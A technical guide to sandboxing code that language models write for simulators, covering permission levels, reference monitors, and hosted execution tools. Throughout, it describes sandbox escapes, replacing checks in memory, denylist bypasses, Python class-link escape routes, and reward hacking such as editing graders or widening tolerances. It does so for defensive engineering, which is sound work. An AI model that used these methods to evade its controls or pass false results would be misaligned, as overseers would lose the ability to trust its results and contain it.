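# Containing a code-generating model that can write, install or modify its own simulator

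## Why models write their own simulators and what a sandbox has to protect

A simulator, such as a physics engine or game engine, is a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state. Some AI systems let a large language model write such a program, or the input for an existing one, and then run it to answer a question, plan actions or train another AI system. The machine then runs code that no person has read, and its output determines what the system does next. Containment means keeping this code from damaging the machine, anything the machine can reach, or the results that people take from the run.

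The basic pipeline starts with a question, for example how long a block takes to fall 5 m from rest and how fast it is moving when it lands, with g = 9.81 m/s² and no air resistance. A language model, the generator, writes code for a simulator. An ordinary program, the harness, extracts the code from the reply and runs it in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes, devices and network addresses the code can reach. When the code finishes, the harness collects the output. It can add the output to the generator's prompt, so that the generator can answer the question or repair its program, or it can pass the output to a grader, a program that decides whether the result counts as success. During training or automated search, the grader's decision also determines which programs the system keeps, and the loop may run thousands of times without human supervision.

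Anyone can check the falling block's landing time and speed by hand. Since h = ½gt², a block dropped from 5 m lands after t = √(2h/g) = √(10/9.81), or about 1.01 s, at a speed of gt, or about 9.9 m/s. A simulator works in short time steps. At each step, it moves the block by its velocity times the length of the step, then adds g times that length to the velocity. It stops when the block reaches the ground.

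### From Mind's Eye to code world models

Liu, Wei and colleagues described an early version of this pipeline in *Mind's Eye* (2022). They asked GPT-3 which of two baseballs would fall faster from the same height, and it chose the heavier one. Their system gave such questions to a small language model trained on 200,000 pairs of questions and scene descriptions. The small model wrote the scene as an XML file for the physics engine MuJoCo, with a mass of 10 for the heavier ball and 1 for the lighter. MuJoCo ran the scene, another program turned the outcome into a one-sentence hint, and a larger language model answered the question with the hint in its prompt.

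Liu and colleagues tested this on 39 kinds of physics question. Their abstract gives average gains of 27.9 percentage points without worked examples in the prompt and 46.0 with them. Their average across all model sizes is lower but still large, at 18.4 and 34.2 points. Without worked examples, a 1.3-billion-parameter model with hints scored about the same as a 175-billion-parameter model without hints.

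The generator in *Mind's Eye* wrote only data. It could describe the wrong scene, but it could not change the code that computes the motion. Liu and colleagues rely on this when they argue that the physics engine guarantees a correct simulation.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) gave up that separation. Its agent moves through small grid worlds, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and records every step. The generator, GPT-4, receives a sample of the record and writes one Python function that computes the next state and another that computes the reward and whether the agent has reached its goal. The harness runs the program against the record and sends GPT-4 the cases the program got wrong, for up to 50 rounds of revision. A planner then uses the finished program to search for good moves. The language model "builds a simulation of the world", as Tang and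 colleagues put it, instead of simulating the world itself.

Written simulators are appealing largely because they need fewer model calls. A language model acting as the simulator must be called at every step, whereas a program needs calls only until it works. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "code world model" for a simulator that a language model has written as an ordinary program. It reported that these programs ran four to six orders of magnitude faster than a language model acting as the simulator. The tests covered 18 environments, some with continuous motion, and used only ten recorded trajectories for most of them. The method assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the program can observe all of it, which is not true of many real-world settings.

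The idea has since spread. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists code world models as an emerging paradigm, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between simulating a world and building a simulation to run later. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest inventory. Generators now write web pages that stand in for the next screen of an application, state machines that imitate websites, and complete game simulators from written rules. One pipeline has produced more than 1,000 environments, and another has produced more than 45,000 from about 10,000 code repositories, each packaged with the software it needs. Developers train other agents in these environments, so an error in an environment can carry over to the agents trained in it. Li and colleagues find no transferable standard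 for what makes a synthesised environment correct. They also describe CLI-Gym, a pipeline that constructs tasks by deliberately damaging a healthy software installation with destructive commands, so the sandbox has to confine the damage to that installation.

Other recent systems keep changing the simulator after building it. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the highest of its three capability levels for systems that revise their own world model when its predictions fail. *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a coding agent that rewrites the mechanisms of a game world as the game goes on, though so far it exists only as a prototype with simple worlds. In *BWM-Forge* (Tongji University, 2026), agents write and run scene programs for the 3D graphics software Blender, a reviewing agent corrects them, and the harness stores the lessons for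 later tasks. Generators that once wrote only an input file can now change the simulator and material that remains after the run. An engineer can decide in advance how much a generator may change by choosing one of six permission levels.

### What there is to protect

Five things are at risk when generated code runs.

- The host is the machine on which the sandbox runs. Code can fill its disk or exhaust its memory, and a flaw in the sandbox may let the code run commands on the host directly.
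- Credentials are the keys and passwords with which the harness calls the generator, downloads software or stores results. They often sit in environment variables or configuration files, within easy reach of any program that starts in the same place.
- Other systems on the network may trust the host. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force, already warned that networked computers accept each other's messages on questionable grounds, so that a malicious user who controls one may compromise all of them.
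- Other runs share things with this one: a temporary directory, a cache of packages, a store of lessons like the one in *BWM-Forge*.
- The truth of the result matters because people and programs act on it.

Two different failures threaten what a sandbox has to protect. One is an escape, in which generated code reaches something it should not. For example, a simulator for the falling block could correctly report a time of 1.01 s and a speed of 9.9 m/s while also reading the harness's key and sending it to an outside address. Checking only the answer would not reveal the leak.

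A program can falsify a result without escaping its sandbox. Suppose it opens no forbidden file but sets g to 1.62 m/s², the value on the Moon. It then reports that the block takes 2.48 s to fall 5 m instead of 1.01 s, even though the isolation worked as intended. A program that always returns 1.01 s is harder to catch, because its answer is right for 5 m and wrong only for other heights (from 10 m, the block takes 1.43 s). The code might also change the grader so that every answer passes.

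An engineer needs both isolation, to prevent harm such as a stolen key, and checks on the simulator's results, to catch errors such as a wrong value of g, because neither can replace the other. Code that breaks out of its sandbox can also overwrite the recorded data that the harness uses to check the simulator, which can let a false result pass.

### Three causes of harmful code

Mistakes are the most common cause. Dainese and colleagues found that generated programs sometimes fail to run, and their method gives the generator up to three attempts at each repair. A crash is easy to notice, but if the simulator of the falling block uses a time step of 0.1 s, it may wrongly report a landing after 1.1 s at 10.8 m/s, with no error message. If its loop waits for the height to equal exactly zero, the loop may never end, because the block steps from just above the ground to just below it. If the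 program also writes a line to a log at every step, it will eventually fill the disk.

An attacker can also cause harm deliberately. Generators read web pages, documentation and package descriptions, and anyone who controls one of these texts can insert instructions that the generator follows when it writes code. An attacker can also publish a package with a useful name and hidden malicious code, then wait for a generator to request it. The simulator's own code may then be flawless and still do damage through what it imports. Anderson described an older form of this problem, in which the Air Force could not certify that nobody had left a "trap door" in an operating system as long as the manufacturer maintained it. A pipeline that installs public packages has the same problem with many more suppliers.

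The remaining cause is reward hacking. Training and search both favour programs that score well, even if they do so for the wrong reason. Dainese and colleagues score a program by the share of recorded transitions it predicts, so a table listing those transitions would get full marks without simulating anything. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the procedure tries many programs and keeps the ones that score best.

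In WorldCoder, the generator writes the reward function too. Tang and colleagues require a program in which the goal looks attainable, even before the agent has received a reward, so the generator has to invent a reward. If the goal is to open a door with a key, it might reward the agent for touching the key. This makes the agent explore, and it is safe in their experiments because the generator cannot edit the real game, which returns the true reward and shows when the invented one is wrong. Without that outside game, nothing would check the reward the generator wrote. Other systems have faced the same problem, and Li and colleagues describe training methods that compute the reward by a fixed rule to avoid the reward hacking that using a language model as a judge invites.

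An engineer needs to know which of these causes a control is meant to withstand. Anderson complained that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls contained accidents and errors but did not hold against deliberate attacks. A time limit works well against infinite loops but does little against planted code that can copy a key in half a second. It also does not protect the grader, which repeated search for a higher score will put the most pressure on.

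### The reference monitor and the confinement problem

Computer security had a standard for such controls long before language models. The Anderson report considers a computer whose users can all write and run their own programs, any of which may be hostile. It proposes a reference monitor, a component that checks each program's every access to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The report sets three requirements for the monitor.

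1. Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
2. The system invokes it at every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The list takes the form of a matrix, with programs in the rows and the things they might use in the columns. For the falling block it could look like this:

| | Working directory | Recorded trajectories | Grader | Key to the generator | Network |
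|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated simulator | read, write | none | none | none | none |
| Harness | read, write | read | execute | read | generator only |
| Grader | read | read | – | none | none |

Writing the matrix is easy, but systems often fail to enforce it. Anderson's example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions made it too large to meet the third. Successful break-ins had already shown that it could be tampered with. The same requirements apply to a present-day harness. One that loads generated Python into its own process fails because the generated code can replace the harness's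 functions.

Even a perfect reference monitor only controls access. If the access matrix lets a simulator write to its working directory, the monitor will allow it to write a false landing time there. Checking whether the result is true requires separate tests, such as replaying recorded states and actions through the simulator and comparing the output.

A sandbox also has to protect secrets. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to keep a running program from transmitting "information to any other program except its caller". He was concerned with a customer who gives confidential data to a service that somebody else wrote. In the simulator pipeline, the harness is the caller and the generated code is the service. A leak generally leaves no sign, as Lampson points out, so an engineer cannot count on noticing it afterwards and has to close the channels beforehand.

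Finding all the channels is hard. For example, a program without network access can still signal to another program on the same machine through the processor load it causes. Confinement must also cover whatever the program calls, so an untrusted package needs the same limits as the simulator that imports it. Lampson's definition leaves one channel open, the reply to the caller. That channel is a risk in this pipeline because the harness may paste the reply into the generator's prompt, where free text from a planted package could act as a new instruction. The harness can greatly narrow the channel by accepting only the data it needs, which for the falling block is two numbers, a time and a speed.

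## Choosing how much the model may change

The controls a pipeline needs depend on what its generator may change, so an engineer decides that first. The table below defines six permission levels, each of which includes everything the lower-numbered levels allow. The last column gives the weakest enforcement that is adequate when the generated code may contain mistakes, an attacker's instructions or tricks that earn a high score.

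| Level | What the generator can do | What can go wrong | Weakest adequate enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set parameters or write a scene file for one fixed simulator | Wrong or extreme values; a file format that loads code or reads other files | A validator that accepts only listed elements and value ranges, and a simulator without unapproved plugins or access to other files |
| 2 | Write code in a restricted language that calls a fixed interface | Endless loops; an interface call that does more than its designer intended; a flaw in the interpreter | An interpreter with no operations outside the interface, plus limits on time and memory |
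| 3 | Run unrestricted code in a fixed image | Replacing the simulator's functions in memory; reading any file in the sandbox; attacking the host | A sandbox that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces, with no secrets inside and no open network, and checks that run outside it |
| 4 | Install packages | Malicious packages; install scripts that run code; unexpected versions | Level 3 controls, plus a package mirror with an allowlist of packages and versions |
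| 5 | Change the simulator's source or the runtime | Wrong physics in every later run; altered libraries; disabled checks | Level 4 controls, plus tests from outside the sandbox and a fresh image after each run |
| 6 | Change the harness or the sandbox configuration | Removing the limits or the grader | An outer system that the generator cannot change, which reviews each proposal and applies it |

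### The falling block at each level

The question of the block that falls 5 m fits every level, with small additions for the higher ones.

1. The generator writes a scene for the physics engine MuJoCo with a block 5 m above the ground. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists a default gravity of 9.81 m/s² downwards and a default time step of 0.002 s. With these values the block reaches the ground at step 505, or after 1.010 s. The harness runs the engine and reads the time itself, so the generator can only describe the wrong scene.
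2. The generator writes a program in a small language with three operations, which set the height, advance the simulation by one step and read the state. The program may loop forever or return a time that matches no state it read. It cannot change g, because the language has no operation for that.
3. The generator writes Python in an image that contains MuJoCo. It can now compare a hundred drop heights and plot them. It can also read every file in the sandbox and change g while the simulation runs.
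4. The question now includes air resistance on a tumbling block, so the generator installs an aerodynamics package. The package runs with the same permissions as the generated code, and its author can change g as well.
5. The block now falls from 400 km, where g is only about 8.7 m/s². MuJoCo's standard setting is one gravity vector for the whole scene, so the generator edits the source to make gravity weaken with height. A slip in that edit gives every later run in the same environment a wrong g, even if the later code is correct.
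6. A finer time step makes the run exceed its time limit, so the generator raises the limit in the harness's configuration. The same permission lets it widen the accepted error in the landing time from 0.01 s to 2 s. The 2.48 s of a fall on the Moon then passes as correct.

### Scene files that run code or read other files

Level 1 is safe only if a scene file can do nothing except describe objects. That requires a format that cannot load plugins, name other files or carry serialised objects, which are program objects saved as bytes for another program to rebuild.

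A MuJoCo scene can name a plugin, which is compiled code that computes a force, a sensor reading or a shape. MuJoCo's *Extensions* explains that the engine rejects a scene that names a plugin the application has not registered, so the scene file cannot bring its own code. However, some applications register plugins by loading every library in a chosen directory. The manual suggests this for applications that open any user's scenes, and MuJoCo's own viewer does it. The MuJoCo package for ros2_control, a robot control framework, does the same with a plugin directory next to its executable. A library normally runs its registration code as soon as it loads, before any scene names it, so a generator that can write one file into such a directory can run compiled code inside the simulator. The harness should therefore load a fixed list of plugins from a directory that the generator cannot write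 to.

Scenes can also load other files. MuJoCo's `include` element takes a relative path, which may lead to another directory. The included file must be valid XML for MuJoCo, so this is a poor way to steal a key, but it could load a scene from another run. An application can also register a resource provider, which fetches files whose names start with a certain prefix. The manual's example is a provider that downloads files from the internet. Once such a provider is registered, a line in a scene file can make the simulator send a network request. The harness can prevent most of this access by passing meshes and textures to MuJoCo in memory and running the loader where it can reach no other files.

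Asset data caused a failure of this kind in BlenderMCP, a tool that connects language models to the 3D program Blender. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66004* (2026), the tool accepted file paths that led outside its asset directory. An attacker could supply such paths, for example through prompt injection, to overwrite sensitive files and gain lasting code execution. Programs can prevent such flaws by fully resolving each path and refusing any that ends outside the permitted directory.

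Serialised objects are even more dangerous. A file in Python's pickle format can tell the program loading it to call functions, so opening the file can run code. The Hacker News (2026) reported a critical flaw of this type in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics platform, which unpickled data from unauthenticated network connections. A readable configuration file can also cause code to run. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes this problem in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models. When MLflow loads a model, it imports a Python module named in the model's configuration, so whoever wrote the configuration chooses the code that runs. A level 1 pipeline should accept only formats that hold numbers and text, and the harness should choose the loader.

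A validator also has to read the scene the same way the simulator does. MuJoCo allows a scene to repeat its `option` section and uses the last value it finds, so a validator that reads only the first section may find 9.81 m/s² while the engine uses 1.62. A separate flag switches gravity off during the run but leaves the stored value at 9.81, so the block hangs in the air. MuJoCo's decoders, which translate other file formats, can add scene elements that are missing from the main XML file. It is safer to compile the scene in MuJoCo first and then check the compiled values, including flags. For the falling block, the allowlist can be limited to a ground plane, a box and a starting height.

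### Replacing a simulator in memory

An engineer who moves to level 3 might install MuJoCo in the image, make its files read-only and describe the generator as limited to one simulator. This setup does not enforce the intended limit, because read-only files determine what a new process loads, but generated code can still alter the copy in memory.

When a Python program imports a library, the interpreter creates an object that holds the library's functions under their names. The program can assign a different function to any of those names. If it replaces the function that advances the simulation by one step, any code in the same process that looks up the function through that object will call the replacement, including the harness if it runs there. The files on disk and their checksums stay the same, so inspecting them won't reveal the change.

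MuJoCo also has documented features that change its results from inside. Python programs can install callbacks, functions that the engine calls during its computation. A callback that pushes the block upwards with 8.19 newtons per kilogram reduces Earth's gravity to the Moon's, so the block lands after 2.48 s even though the scene file is correct. The Python interface also gives direct access to the engine's memory, so a program can move the block between two steps.

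Researchers use callbacks to model custom sensors and motors, and programmers often replace functions when they test software, so a generator may do either without trying to cheat. CIRCL's *Improper Control of Dynamically-Managed Code Resources*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that fail to restrict changes to their own variables, objects and functions. Ordinary Python restricts almost none of these changes. The preinstalled libraries in Google Cloud's *Code Execution*, a hosted sandbox, include one for "monkey patching" (replacing functions in a running program). Removing it would not help, because a plain assignment has the same effect.

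Read-only files still matter, because a change in memory normally ends with the process, and the next process loads the original simulator. This is the practical difference between level 3 and level 5. At level 5 the generator can change the files, and the change affects every process that later starts in that environment, including one the harness starts to check the result. The generator could do this without editing the simulator's own source, by altering the Python interpreter, a mathematical library or an environment variable that determines which program a command starts.

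Permission to write ordinary files can accidentally become level 5. CIRCL lists a May 2026 vulnerability in PraisonAI, a framework for AI agents. PraisonAI's file tools accepted paths outside their directory, which let a caller write a file that Python processes when it starts.

A hosted tool can also keep a change in memory for longer than one request. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, newer versions of the tool can preserve the Python interpreter's state when a developer reuses a container, the isolated environment in which the code runs, so a function replaced during one request could affect the next. By default, Anthropic starts a new container for each request, which removes the change. Google Cloud's sandboxes can keep their memory for up to 14 days.

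### Why checks must run outside the process

Like the simulator, a time limit, an import filter or a comparison with the expected 1.01 s is a program, so it too can be replaced in memory.

1. A check consists of instructions and data, which sit in files before it starts and in memory while it runs.
2. Anyone who can change those instructions or data can decide the outcome, so the check binds the generator only if the generator cannot change them.
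3. At levels 1 and 2, a validator or interpreter reads the generator's output and carries out only the operations it recognises. If it has no flaws, the output has no way to alter it.
4. From level 3 upwards, generated code can alter nearly everything in its own process, including any check that runs there.
5. Adding another check to guard the existing one does not help if both run in that process. MuJoCo has a function that returns the installed callback, for example, but generated code can replace this function too. The manual also warns against using it for callbacks that a program installed without the Python interface.
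6. Enforcement therefore has to run in a separate process whose files and memory the generated code cannot write to. The operating system or a virtual machine has to keep the two apart, because a promise in the code would be open to the same changes.

For the falling block, the harness can run MuJoCo in a separate process from the generated Python program. The program sends a starting height and receives states, and the harness reads the landing time from the simulator's log. The program can still import another copy of MuJoCo and replace its functions, but the harness takes no results from that copy, so the generator is in practice limited to one simulator.

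This arrangement requires a simulator that the engineer trusts. If the generator wrote the simulator, the harness still has to test it against recorded data that the generator cannot change.

Requiring a generated program to have a certain form does not contain it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenWorld, a framework in which a person declares the state, actions, rules and invariants (conditions that must hold in every state). A language model writes only the function that computes the next state. The framework accepts the function if it has the required signature and runs in a sandbox on test cases without breaking an invariant. A second model can also review it.

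The signature fixes the function's name and arguments, but the model can write anything in the body, so containment depends on the sandbox. The invariants check only part of the function's behavior. If the invariants for the falling block required only that its height never rise or drop below zero, a simulator with the Moon's gravity would pass. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weak three-billion-parameter generator, the invariant tests accepted every program, yet none reproduced the true rules in every case.

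A check that the generator can change may still be useful to it. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested coding agents on 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose games do not explain their rules. In one variant, the agent's workspace contained programs that compared its simulator with recorded observations. The prompt told the agent to run them, but the controlling program did not enforce this or evaluate their output. This variant scored highest in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort, sometimes narrowly, and used substantially more resources. It also came with a fixed interface and templates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks. The checks could show the agent where its simulator was wrong, but the score came from the game itself. They would not work as a safeguard, because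 an agent with a shell could edit or skip them.

Level 6 lets the generator change the harness, so something outside the harness has to enforce the limits. Without that outer layer, the generator can remove each control in turn, and the system has no containment. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, for example, a developer can save a network policy in a template, and later requests that use the template cannot broaden it. OpenAI's hosted shell has a similar rule. A request can narrow the organisation's allowlist, but it fails if it names a domain that isn't on the list. A generator that wrote these requests could tighten the network policy but never loosen it.

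### What the higher levels are for

The lower levels rule out many useful tasks. *Mind's Eye* could work at level 1 because its questions fitted an existing physics engine. A code world model needs at least level 2, since the generator has to write the rules.

How much the model should be allowed to change also depends on the kind of world it simulates. Li and colleagues divide simulated worlds into physical, digital, social and abstract ones. Abstract worlds, such as planning puzzles, have formal rules that a short program can often express. Digital worlds include websites, terminals and code repositories, and their behaviour depends on real software. A generator that builds a realistic terminal may need level 4 so that it can install packages. If it has to break and repair the installed software, as in CLI-Gym, it needs level 5. Level 6 is mainly for agents that improve their own tools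 and working methods.

Level 2's narrow permissions might be enough when the state is simple, because the simulator's functions then need little more than arithmetic and conditions. Schwoebel and colleagues tested worlds such as a triage queue and a software team's backlog, in which the state is a small record of named values. The accepted programs matched hand-written reference simulators in all 24 test runs of 20 steps.

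The case for level 3 is stronger in open-ended exploration. All of Rodionov's agents had files, a shell and Python. Even those that only had to describe the game in words could write small programs whenever a calculation helped. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, these text-based agents completed every level of the 25 games in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov did not test agents without code, so the result does not measure how much level 3 contributed. The model was also released after the games became public, and Rodionov did not test it on unseen games.

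A fixed library list reduces the risk from malicious packages but, less obviously, makes a wrong result more likely. The lists that Anthropic and Google Cloud publish include the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy but no physics engine. This hardly matters for simulating a falling block, which takes about ten lines of Python. To simulate a robot hand gripping a cup, however, the generator would have to write its own code to handle contact and friction, and that untested code would replace an engine that many people have used and corrected.

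An engineer can often extend a low level instead of granting a higher one. If a task needs MuJoCo, the engineer can add a reviewed version to the image, and the generator stays at level 3. For the fall from 400 km, an engineer could write and register a plugin that corrects gravity for height, and the generator could refer to it from a scene file at level 1 instead of changing the source.

### What hosted tools allow

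Companies that run generated code for their customers differ in how much they let the model change. Anthropic's tool runs Bash and Python in a container with no internet access, and Google Cloud's sandbox has no network access. Both limit the model to preinstalled libraries. According to Google's *コードの実行* ("Code execution"), the Gemini API's tool runs only Python, for at most 30 seconds, and users cannot install their own libraries.

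A company's consumer products can differ from its developer tools. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) found that ChatGPT had gained these abilities but could find no documentation of them. In an earlier post, he described the sandbox in Claude's app, which, unlike Anthropic's developer tool, could install Python packages through a proxy with a strict allowlist. A hosted product can evidently move from level 3 to level 4 without a clear announcement, so an engineer who relies on a fixed library list should regularly test whether installation still fails.

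| Tool | What it runs | Packages and network | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's developer tool | Bash and Python | Fixed list; no network | 3 |
| Google Cloud's sandbox | Generated code with listed libraries | Fixed list; no network | 3 |
| Google's Gemini API tool | Python | Fixed list | 3 |
| OpenAI's hosted sandbox | Python, Node.js and command-line tools | Developer can add packages; network on by default | 4, or 3 with the network off |
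| ChatGPT, according to Willison | Bash, Python and other code | Python and Node.js packages | 4 |
| Claude's app, according to Willison | Python and Node.js | Packages from allowlisted registries | 4 |

At level 3, the ban on installing libraries is enforced largely by blocking network access. Google Cloud's image includes pip, the standard Python installer, but pip cannot download anything without a connection. The generator can still write a library's source code itself, and Anthropic's tool accepts uploaded Python files. A fixed list of libraries keeps public registries, and attackers who use them, away from the sandbox, but it does not reduce what generated code can do once it runs there.

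According to OpenAI's documentation, commands in its hosted shell run without `sudo`, the usual way to gain administrator rights on Linux. This normally protects the system's interpreter and libraries from changes. A program can still put a modified copy of a library in its working directory and import that copy instead, so the harness should never run its checks from there.

OpenAI's hosted sandbox lets a developer install packages before the agent starts. The developer lists the packages, pins their versions and can add setup commands. If a setup command fails, the agent does not start. Outbound network access is on by default, so an agent with a shell could probably download more packages during the run. A developer who installs MuJoCo in advance and disables the network should get a level 3 sandbox in which the agent can't download anything else.

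## Restricting the language the model can use

At levels 1 and 2, the language itself limits what the generated code can do. An engineer can either forbid the dangerous parts of ordinary Python or an ordinary shell, or start with an interpreter that can only compute and add the few functions the task needs. The first approach is easier to set up but much harder to make safe.

Suppose the falling-block simulator tries to open the file of recorded trajectories, from which it could copy the correct landing time. The point at which this request fails depends on the method.

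| Method | Where the request fails | What could let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree filter | Before the program starts, when the filter finds a call to `open` | The program reaches the same function by another route |
| Command denylist | Before a shell command runs, when its text matches a forbidden pattern | A command that is not on the list also reads files |
| Interpreter with allowlisted functions | During the run, when the interpreter finds that `open` is not on its list | A permitted function or object leads to one that opens files |
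| Purpose-built interpreter | During the run, when the interpreter passes the request to the harness, which has shared no directory | A flaw in the interpreter, or a careless function that the harness supplies |
| WebAssembly | When the program loads or makes the call, because the host has supplied no way to open the file | A host that supplies too much, or a flaw in the software that runs the program |

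### Filtering source code before it runs

Python turns source text into a syntax tree before running it, and every import, function call and loop is a node in that tree. A harness can build the same tree without running the program, search it for forbidden imports and reject the program if it finds one. The check is fast, and the harness can send the generator a precise error message.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training pipeline that bans certain Python modules. A language model writes small Python programs, then learns by solving puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output. Before a program becomes a puzzle, the pipeline checks that it returns a result without errors, uses no banned modules (the list includes `sys` and `shutil`), and gives the same output when run twice. The prompt lists the banned modules, and a proposal that fails the checks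 earns a reward of −1.

The paper puts the test run before the module check, so the filter keeps a dangerous program out of the training data only after the program has run once. A list of modules also doesn't cover `open`, which is built into Python and needs no import. Finally, the penalty depends on the filter, so it would not discourage a program that reached a banned function by a route the filter missed.

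### Denylists of shell commands

Agents that work in a terminal often have a denylist of forbidden commands. They usually also have an allowlist of commands that run without approval, and they ask the user about the rest. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, point out that users approve 93% of these requests, so a dangerous command missing from the denylist will probably run.

A denylist compares the text of a command with patterns, but the harm depends on what the command does. One project blocked six common commands for displaying text whenever they named a file of secret settings, but standard tools for copying and comparing files could still print it.

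Chen and Lin built ShellSieve, a program that searches for such gaps, and applied it to 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. They define a fragile list by two conditions.

1. The list blocks at least one command that performs the operation, which suggests that its author wanted to prevent it.
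2. At least one other available command performs the same operation, and the list does not block it.

Across the seven operations, the number of fragile lists ranged from 69.0% to 98.6% of the number that met the first condition. This range reflects different operations, although the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) attributes it to different classes of bypass.

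A language model proposes a command with arguments, and ShellSieve checks whether it works by running it in a sandbox on a file that contains a random marker. For a read, the test succeeds only if the marker appears in the output. If the test fails, the model gets up to five attempts to repair the command. The model probably misses some working commands, so the true share of fragile lists may be higher than the measured share. However, a fragile list is not evidence of an attack, and another layer may still protect the file.

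The gaps arose mainly because list authors overlooked less popular commands and probably left out versatile ones to keep them available for other work. Commands that performed several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that performed only one. The short documentation for most of the commands that got through described the relevant ability, which contradicted Chen and Lin's further suspicion that the overlooked commands had obscure abilities.

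Completing a denylist to block reading on a standard Debian installation would mean adding an average of 217 commands, and any newly installed program could require more. A generator with level 3 permissions can read a file without using an overlooked command by writing a Python program that opens it, because the denylist checks only the command that starts Python.

### Why filtering full Python fails

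Python programs can reach functions without naming them. Every value, even a plain number, has a link to its class, and every class has links to the more general classes it builds on. These links lead to a class that all others build on, and from there to every class the interpreter has loaded. Some of those classes give access to functions that open files or start programs. A filter that deletes the name `open` therefore leaves the function in memory, where a program can still reach it in many ways.

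django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference*, written for a game server whose users program objects in Python, treats this as the standard way out of a Python sandbox. The server removes the functions that make it easiest to follow these links. But a filter has to close every path, while an attacker needs only one. A filter that reads source code has the further difficulty that a program can assemble a name while it runs, so the forbidden word need not appear in the source.

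Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python, uses a stricter method. According to the *smolagents documentation*, the library's local executor loads the code's syntax tree and carries out one operation at a time, rather than giving the code to the standard interpreter. The executor accepts only imports the developer has listed, limits the number of operations and refuses any operation it does not define, according to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*.

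Researchers still found ways to escape the sandbox. *CVE-2025-5120*, a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in smolagents version 1.14.0 that let code use permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary commands. GitLab lists 1.17.0 as the fixed version. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) reports another flaw, in versions before 1.21.0. The executor did not fully check access to Python's special attributes, which expose an object's internal links.

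Both flaws show why an allowlist of modules is less restrictive than it looks. Each permitted module brings its own functions, objects and imports, most of which the developer never reviewed. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* therefore advises writing narrow tools for each task instead of extending the import list. Even a module that seems harmless can be misused without an escape. In Hugging Face's example, generated code could use Pillow, an image library, to fill the disk with thousands of pictures.

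### Interpreters that start with no access

A purpose-built interpreter avoids the problem of hidden paths by leaving out the dangerous functions. Monty, written in Rust by the software company Pydantic, implements part of Python for code that language models write. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, the interpreter contains no operation that touches the host's files, network, environment variables or processes. By default, generated code can read the clock and obtain random numbers, but the harness can fix the time and the random seed, which also makes repeated runs of a simulator give the same result.

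Monty handles a call to `open` in four steps.

1. The interpreter pauses the program and produces a description of the request.
2. A component outside the interpreter compares the path with the directories that the harness has shared.
3. If no shared directory contains the path, the component refuses, and the program receives a `PermissionError`.
4. If one does, the component carries out the operation within that directory and returns the result.

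By default the harness shares nothing, so the falling-block simulator cannot open the recorded trajectories. The harness can share a directory for reading only, or let the program write to a temporary copy in memory. Pydantic's *Filesystem and sandbox boundary* explains that Monty does not let a harness share a directory for writing and one of its subdirectories for reading only, because a program could then change the subdirectory's files through the parent directory's path.

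The harness can also supply its own functions, but they run with the harness's full permissions. A function that returns the contents of any file path it is given would undo the restriction. Monty's time limits count only the time the program spends executing, and they restart each time the harness sends more code to the same session. Local installations have no overall deadline by default, so the harness has to set one. It should also discard any session that exceeds a limit, because the session's memory may be corrupt.

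Leaving functions out does not protect against errors in the interpreter. In 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could steal a secret from a server running Monty. Hewitt (2026) reports in *Hack Monty* that a security researcher succeeded in less than 48 hours. Monty's memory cleanup could free an object that the program was still using, and a small section of code without Rust's usual safety checks made this error exploitable. Version 0.0.16 fixed the cleanup so that it keeps objects still in use. Another researcher found a weakness in the contest's file system that did not reveal the secret, and Pydantic fixed that too.

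Hewitt finds it reassuring that almost 1.5 million requests produced only one escape. That number is weak evidence, because many requests may have tested the same ideas. Before the contest, Pydantic had noted that a number of people seemed to have tried to break out and nobody had succeeded. Monty is safer after the repair, but it still has a short track record.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format for a virtual processor. Its instructions can do calculations and use the program's own block of memory, but none of them can open a file or a network connection. A program has to import functions for those tasks from its host, and it does not load if the host fails to supply any function it imports. WASI, a standard set of system functions for WebAssembly, includes one for opening files, but it works only in directories that the host has made available.

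This rule limits what the program can do only if the functions the host supplies are safe. Pyodide runs the standard Python interpreter in WebAssembly and connects Python code to the surrounding JavaScript program. JavaScript has little access to the user's files in a browser, but on a server running Node.js it can normally open files and start programs, so Python code can use this connection to escape the sandbox.

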